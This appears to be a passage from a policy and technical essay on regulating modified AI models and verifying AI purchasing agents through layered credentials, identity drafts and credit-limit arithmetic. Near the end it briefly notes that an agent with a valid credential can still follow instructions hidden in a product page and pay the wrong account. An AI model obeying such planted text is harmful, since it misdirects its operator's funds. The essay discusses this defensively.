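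The Commission has some room to deal with such cases, because the underlying test is a significant change, compute is only an indicator of one, and the Commission says a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary. It could argue that a small fine-tuning run that taught a model to help build weapons had significantly changed the model's systemic risk. But the Commission's FAQ equates the exceptional circumstances with crossing the threshold, so a company that had read it could fairly reply that it had no warning.

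Some changes to an agent need no training. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* describes a maintenance assistant that looks up answers in a company's documents. If the documents are out of date, its advice could endanger workers, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Change D, the new prompt and payment tool, also uses no training compute. The compute rule applies to models, so it isn't meant to cover these changes, but a counterparty should not assume that an agent is the same because it has the same model and provider.

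The rule is also unclear for merged models. Averaging the weights of two models takes almost no compute, so if only that step counted, merging would hardly ever make anyone a provider. But the Commission includes the training of both parents when it calculates a merged model's cumulative compute. If the second parent's training also counts as compute "used for the modification", anyone who merges two equally large models becomes a provider. The guidelines also don't explain whether successive modifications add up. If they don't, three companies could each train a model further with 20 percent of the original compute, giving the last version 60 percent more training without any of them reaching the threshold.

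Better training methods may weaken the rule over time. If training became three times as efficient after a model's release, a modifier could use a ninth of the original compute to achieve what used to take a third, and would stay well below the threshold.

The 10²⁵ figure for systemic risk is becoming outdated too. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the figure dated from 2023, that tens of models would soon pass it, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. If the Commission raises it, the fallback threshold for modifiers of these models will also rise, because it is defined as a third of that figure.

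### Testing for changed behavior instead

A regulator could ask directly whether the modified model behaves differently from the original. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research center, sets out two ways to measure this. One is to compare the models' capability profiles, meaning how well each does at different kinds of task. The other is to compare their answers question by question, which can reveal changes that don't show up in overall scores. For example, two models that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly have the same score, but if they have no wrong answers in common, one is right and the other wrong on 40 questions.

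Testing is slow and expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies such as the fine-tuning method, the compute and the amount of data. They recommend experiments on how well these predict changes in behavior. They leave the choice of threshold to policymakers, and argue that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. They know of no technique for calculating in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behavior, and doubt that one will exist soon. Without one, a compute threshold can't guarantee that fine-tuning below it will change behavior only slightly.

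Their starting example was a developer that builds a new version of its own model. Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, the new version counts as the same model however differently it behaves, so no behavioral test is needed.

Hacker and Holweg propose keeping a compute threshold for modifications by companies other than the original developer, but adding "consequence scanning", which checks whether the modification introduces a new risk or increases an existing one. They also want the original developer to test the base model in general use and the modifier to test its version in the setting where it will be used. If someone keeps a copy of the base model, investigators can later give both versions the same input to see whether the modification caused a fault.

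*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests limiting any duties to the modifiers most likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. These modifiers could, for example, be required to test for new dangerous capabilities. The paper also considers making the original developers reduce the risks of later modification.

The main argument for keeping compute as the criterion is that it takes little work to check. The wholesaler can apply the one-third rule with a line of arithmetic, whereas comparing two versions' failure rates can take thousands of runs, even for one kind of failure. Requiring that comparison for every fine-tuned model would be excessive. For models with systemic risk, though, a short set of tests for dangerous capabilities seems worth requiring well below the threshold, because those are the models where a low-compute modification could do the most harm.

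### The same change under the high-risk rules

Someone who makes a small change to a high-risk system can become its new provider, because the test of substantial modification does not depend on compute. Pacchiardi and colleagues explain that this test does not apply directly to general-purpose models, because they have no single intended purpose to alter.

One change can therefore have different results for the model and the system built on it. Suppose the retailer's hiring tool runs on the 70-billion-parameter model.

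| Change | New provider of the model? | New provider of the hiring tool? |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer puts its own name on the tool | No | Yes, the retailer |
| The retailer fine-tunes the model on one billion tokens | No | The retailer, if the change is substantial |
| The retailer trains the model on six trillion more tokens | The retailer, if it also puts the model on the market | The retailer, if the change is substantial |
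| The developer updates its own model | No | Probably not, though the wording of Article 25 leaves some doubt |

In the second row, the retailer could be responsible for a new conformity assessment of the tool while the developer remains the provider of the model inside it. A record that names only "the provider" would be ambiguous. It should name the model provider and the system provider separately, since a job applicant complaining about a biased ranking would need the system provider, and an official looking for the model's training summary would need the model provider.

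## Combining the three anchors in one credential

The wholesaler can combine all three anchors. It can bind "buyer-4471" to its own legal identity, list every version of the agent's model and configuration under that identifier, and add fresh hardware evidence when a transaction is risky enough to need it. The supplier would then know who owes the money and learn when the agent changes.

### Three layers and who signs them

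Several parties have to sign the credential because no single party knows everything about the agent. The wholesaler knows its own system prompt but has never seen the weights of the model it rents, while the developer knows the weights but not the prompt. Neither should judge the results of its own tests.

| Layer | Contents | Who signs | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The wholesaler's legal identity, the identifier buyer-4471 and the agent's mandate | An accredited issuer signs the legal identity, for example as a verifiable LEI; an officer of the wholesaler signs the rest | About a year |
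| Version | Version number, date, manifest root, model name, hash of the weights, test results, and a hash of the previous version's record | The wholesaler signs the record; the developer signs the link between model name and hash; an auditor signs the test results | Until the next change |
| Attestation | A hash of the running software, the agent's public key, the current manifest root and a random number from the supplier | The processor and GPU, with keys that their manufacturers have certified | One session |

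Before accepting a large order, the supplier would take four steps:

1. It traces buyer-4471 to the wholesaler and checks that the mandate covers the order.
2. It fetches the newest version record and follows the hashes back to the last version it dealt with.
3. It sends a random number, receives the attestation, and compares the manifest root in it with the one in the version record.
4. It checks the order's signature with the public key in the attestation.

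Because each version record contains a hash of the one before, the wholesaler cannot quietly delete the records from the week in which it ran a bad model. It could still keep two lists and show one to the supplier and the other to an auditor. A public log makes this harder. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) describes one for events such as an agent's creation or suspension. The log's operator regularly publishes a signed summary of all the entries, and outside monitors compare the summaries they receive. Two different summaries of a log of the same length would prove that the log's operator had shown different people different histories.

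Hood argues that an agent cannot forge its own history in this log because a separate "governance platform" signs the entries. But if the wholesaler runs the platform, the wholesaler signs its own agent's history. An outside witness could countersign the summaries, though Hood leaves most of the rules for witnesses to a later draft. The witness would confirm that everyone sees the same entries but would not confirm that the entries are true.

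### Designs that already separate some layers

Three proposals and one product already separate the agent from whoever is responsible for it. The proposals are Internet-Drafts by individuals, not standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it lapses after six months unless the author renews it. The April version of Drake's draft was due to expire on October 16, 2026, and Hood's identifier draft on December 3.

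AGTP is Hood's proposed protocol for traffic between agents and servers. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) gives each agent an Agent-ID, for "what acted", and an Owner-ID, for "who is responsible". The Agent-ID is a SHA-256 hash of the document that created the agent and lasts as long as the agent does. If the agent passes to a new owner, it needs a new Agent-ID. This rule would prevent the hidden sale of names in Tadelis's model, unless the buyer acquired the whole company.

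Changes A to D would leave both of Hood's identifiers the same. AGTP also produces a signed record of each action, linked by a hash to the agent's previous record, but the fields Hood lists do not include the model or the prompt. After a bad order, an investigator could find out which agent placed it and who authorized it, but not which model made the decision.

The base AGTP draft (Hood, 2026) adds an optional header for attestation evidence, but only to responses. The purchasing agent sends requests, so the supplier's server could attest itself to the agent, but the agent could not attest itself to the server. The identifier draft also conflicts with the base draft, which is from the same month. It requires servers to refuse any request without an Owner-ID header, but in the base draft requests do not carry one. The log draft has a circular dependency, because the Agent-ID is the hash of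 a document that includes the log's receipt, but the log can issue that receipt only for an entry that already includes the Agent-ID. Leaving the receipt out of the hash would fix this.

*Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) comes closer to the layered credential. It separates five questions: who is acting, whether they have permission, who vouches for them, what anyone can verify independently, and whether to trust them in future. Each agent carries a "passport", signed by an issuer, that lists the agent's public key and software version, the person or organization it acts for, and an expiry date (three months after issue in Sharif's example). The operator or an outside verifier can separately sign a hash of the agent's code. A wholesaler that counted the model and prompt as part of the code could use this hash to report all four changes, but Sharif does not require that.

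Sharif also requires a separate identity for every running copy of an agent. This lets an operator shut down one compromised copy, but a supplier that had attached a year of orders to one copy's passport would lose the record when that copy stopped.

In *Agent Identity Registry System*, Drake (2026) wants a robot's identity to persist "across software updates, hardware repairs, and operational reassignment", and applies the same permanent registration to software agents. Where possible, the registry ties the registration to a security chip or a similar device, whose key nobody can copy. The chip proves which device is present but not which model it is running, so an agent could go through all four changes and keep its registration. Drake accepts this, and compares the registry to an office that issues birth certificates and leaves policing to others. Drake also doesn't require a human operator,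 which is a bigger problem for the supplier because it may have nobody to bill for a registered agent.

Microsoft Entra Agent ID is generally available and gives agents accounts in a company's directory of users and software. According to Microsoft, each account has a fixed ID and can have a "sponsor", the person or group accountable for the agent. A template called a blueprint holds the login credentials for every agent of one kind, so an administrator can disable them all at once. Microsoft advises that copies of one agent don't need separate identities, which is the opposite of Sharif's rule.

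A service that receives an agent's access token can read which company's directory the token came from, which agent sent it and which blueprint the agent belongs to. Microsoft's documented claims for these tokens do not include the model, the prompt or a hash of either. A company could record them in the tags or custom attributes on the agent's account, but would have to keep them accurate itself. Microsoft recommends keeping blueprint definitions and permission settings in source control, which programmers use to track changes to code. That gives the operator a version history that the supplier cannot check.

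Entra is also mainly for use inside one company. An agent can get tokens only in the directory where its account was created. The wholesaler could publish its blueprint for the supplier to install, but the supplier's directory would then create a new account with a different ID.

| Design | What stays the same | Who answers for the agent | Where a new model or prompt would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
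| Hood's AGTP drafts | Agent-ID, until the owner changes | The owner | Not in the listed fields |
| Sharif's framework | A passport for each running copy, until it expires | The person or organization that the agent acts for | The version number, or a signed code hash if it covers them |
| Drake's registry | A permanent registration, tied to hardware where possible | Possibly nobody | Not in the registry |
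| Entra Agent ID | An account in one company's directory | The sponsor, inside that company | Only in fields that the company fills in itself |

A much simpler scheme, used by one practitioner, puts some of this information in the agent's name. The name gives the model family, role and major version, so a purchasing agent on a Claude model might be "claude:buyer@v1". The practitioner raises the major version only when the agent should have to earn its reputation again, for example after it gains a new power to make decisions. Edits to the prompt or memory do not change it. A separate field holds a hash of the configuration, which investigators can use to look for changes within a version, but the hash does not affect the agent's trust score.

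Under this scheme, change D would produce "claude:buyer@v2", but change A would leave the name the same. Change C would also leave it the same if the cheaper model came from the same family and the wholesaler did not think the swap deserved a new version. Each new major version starts with no record and is given an even chance of being trustworthy. If the supplier started its estimate of a new agent's failure rate at 50 percent instead of 5, it would need 98 clean orders instead of 80 to break even on a $10,000 sale. The names are useful labels for people reading a log, but the supplier would still need the hashes to know what had changed.

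### The purchasing agent after each change

The supplier can use the layered credential to decide how much to risk. It earns $100 on a $10,000 order. Suppose that a failed order costs it whatever part of the price the wholesaler has not paid in advance. The order is worth accepting if that unpaid part is no more than

limit = profit / estimated failure rate.

After 200 clean orders, the estimated failure rate is 1/220, so the limit is $22,000 and the supplier can give credit for the whole order. For a new agent, the rate is 1/20 and the limit is $2,000, but the supplier can still accept the order if the wholesaler pays $8,000 in advance. A smaller order would not help in the same way, because the profit would shrink too.

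The table shows each change separately, starting from the agent with 200 clean orders. Its entries apply if the developer signs a new statement whenever it changes the weights behind a name, and if the wholesaler follows the earlier rules on new versions and new identifiers.

| Change | Operator only | Weights hash only | Manifest only | Layered credential | What the supplier should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
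| A: updated model, same name | No change | New hash | New root; model line changed | New version of buyer-4471 from the same wholesaler, with a newer release of the same model | Lower the limit to $5,500 and ask for a retest |
| B: fine-tuning | No change | New hash | New root; model line changed | New version, with a signed record of which model the wholesaler trained further | Lower the limit to $2,000 and ask for a retest that goes beyond ordering |
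| C: cheaper model | No change | New hash | New root; model line changed | New identifier, linked to buyer-4471 and to the same wholesaler | Lower the limit to $2,000, as for any new agent |
| D: new prompt and payment tool | No change, unless the mandate is wider | No change | New root; prompt and tool lines changed | New identifier, linked to the old one, with a wider mandate | Refuse payments from the agent until it passes a test; retest its ordering |

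The $5,500 limit for change A assumes a 30 percent chance that the update has made the agent as unpredictable as a new one, which gives a failure rate of 1/55. The limit for change B is lower because the developer may have tested its own update, while perhaps only the wholesaler has tested the fine-tuned model. These assumptions are judgments, and a supplier with better evidence should use that instead. If the agent then passes the 299-trial test, the supplier can assume a failure rate of 1 percent and raise the limit to $10,000, which covers the whole order.

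After change D, the supplier can keep accepting bank transfers from the wholesaler's staff while it waits for the agent's payment test. If an attestation doesn't match the version record, the supplier should refuse new credit until the wholesaler explains the difference. The cause may be an honest mistake, such as someone installing an update before signing its record, but the supplier can't tell that from the hashes.

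### A policy for three levels of risk

A counterparty does not need every layer for every dealing. The table applies the credential to the three earlier examples.

| | Printer paper, paid in advance | Stock on 60 days' credit | Access to patient records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Not needed if the payment clears | Verified, with a mandate that covers the debt | Verified, with a signed agreement on handling the records |
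| Version | Ignore | Compare the newest record with the last one seen | Must match the version that an independent auditor tested |
| Attestation | Not needed | For unusually large orders | At the start of every session, covering weights, prompt and tools |
| After a change | Continue | Lower the limit and retest | Refuse until the auditor has tested the new version |
| If a check fails | Continue | Ask for payment in advance | Refuse |

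A program can apply most of this policy. Sharif describes a "Trust Gate" that checks a request before the service acts on it. The gate verifies the agent's passport and trust level, applies the service's rules and spending limits, and checks that nobody has revoked the passport. The supplier would have to add a check that compares version records, because a valid passport does not show whether the agent has changed since its last order.

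Drake suggests a policy based on hardware. A financial service might accept only agents tied to a security chip or a physical key, while a public chat service might accept all agents but limit how many requests the less secure ones can send. Such a policy helps against false identities, but it doesn't help decide whether an agent may read medical records, because an agent on certified hardware can still have a carelessly written prompt.

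The hospital's policy would exclude many agents today because, as Zhou noted, most hosted model services lack the equipment for attestation. Instead of relaxing the requirement, the hospital could run an open-weight model and the agent's scaffold on its own servers and block those servers from sending data out. The outside firm would then supply the software without receiving the records.

### Objections to the layered credential

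The full credential could cost a small operator more than its agent saves. A florist that orders $300 of flowers a week can't spend $550 on 299 trials whenever its model changes. But the florist probably buys its agent from a vendor. If 1,000 shops use the same configuration, the vendor can test it once for 55 cents a shop. Each shop would sign only the operator layer and add its own spending limit. This works as long as the shops don't edit the prompt. Sharing a configuration could also let one attack affect many shops. Microsoft warns that if an attacker compromises a blueprint, every agent under it may be affected.

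Counterparties can help by not asking for layers they don't need. Drake lets agents without special hardware register at the lowest trust level and build a reputation from there. Newcomers would still be at a disadvantage because of fraud by others, as in Friedman and Resnick's model, but having to prepay for flowers is a minor burden. Few services are ready to ask for more anyway. In April 2026, Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers that offer tools to AI models through a common protocol and found that 99.4 percent had no cryptographic check of identity.

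The credential could also expose the wholesaler's business secrets, even if salted hash trees hide the text of the prompt. A mandate that lists every approved seller would show the supplier its competitors' names, so the wholesaler should issue a separate mandate for each seller. The version record could reveal which outside firms provide the agent's tools, but the wholesaler can hide those names from suppliers that don't need to know them. Hood's Agent-ID is also the same on every request, so suppliers could match their records. Pairwise pseudonyms would help less than they do for a private person, because each would still lead to the same public company.

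A more serious danger is that people will mistake a valid credential for proof of good behavior. Sharif warns that a malicious operator can sign claims that are "cryptographically valid but semantically false". Even if every claim is true and every check passes, the agent can still follow instructions hidden in a product page and pay the wrong account.

Summary scores are easy to misread. Hood sorts agents into three trust tiers. Sharif uses five levels, the highest of which means "fully audited", and a busy clerk could read that as "safe to pay". The credential should list who tested the agent, for what, on which version and when. The supplier should also keep controls that don't depend on the credential, such as phoning a known number before it accepts new bank details.

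Finally, if the developer does not disclose change A, every layer stays the same. The version record should therefore state whether the developer has signed a hash for the model or given only a name. If there is only a name, the supplier should lower its limit the longer the model goes unchecked. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each week of a hidden update that makes the agent as unpredictable as a new one. Ignoring what the supplier learns from orders in the meantime, its limit on the $10,000 order would fall as follows.

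| Time since the last check | Chance of a hidden change | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2% | $18,300 |
| 13 weeks | 23% | $6,600 |
| 26 weeks | 41% | $4,300 |
| 52 weeks | 65% | $2,900 |

Microsoft recommends that sponsors confirm every 6 to 12 months that each agent is still needed and properly configured. That may be often enough to find forgotten accounts, but on these figures it is too infrequent for a supplier that gives credit. The wholesaler can check the model far more often with Chauvin and colleagues' cheap outside tests, and sign the latest result into the version record. It could also switch to a developer that promises one fixed set of weights for each model name.
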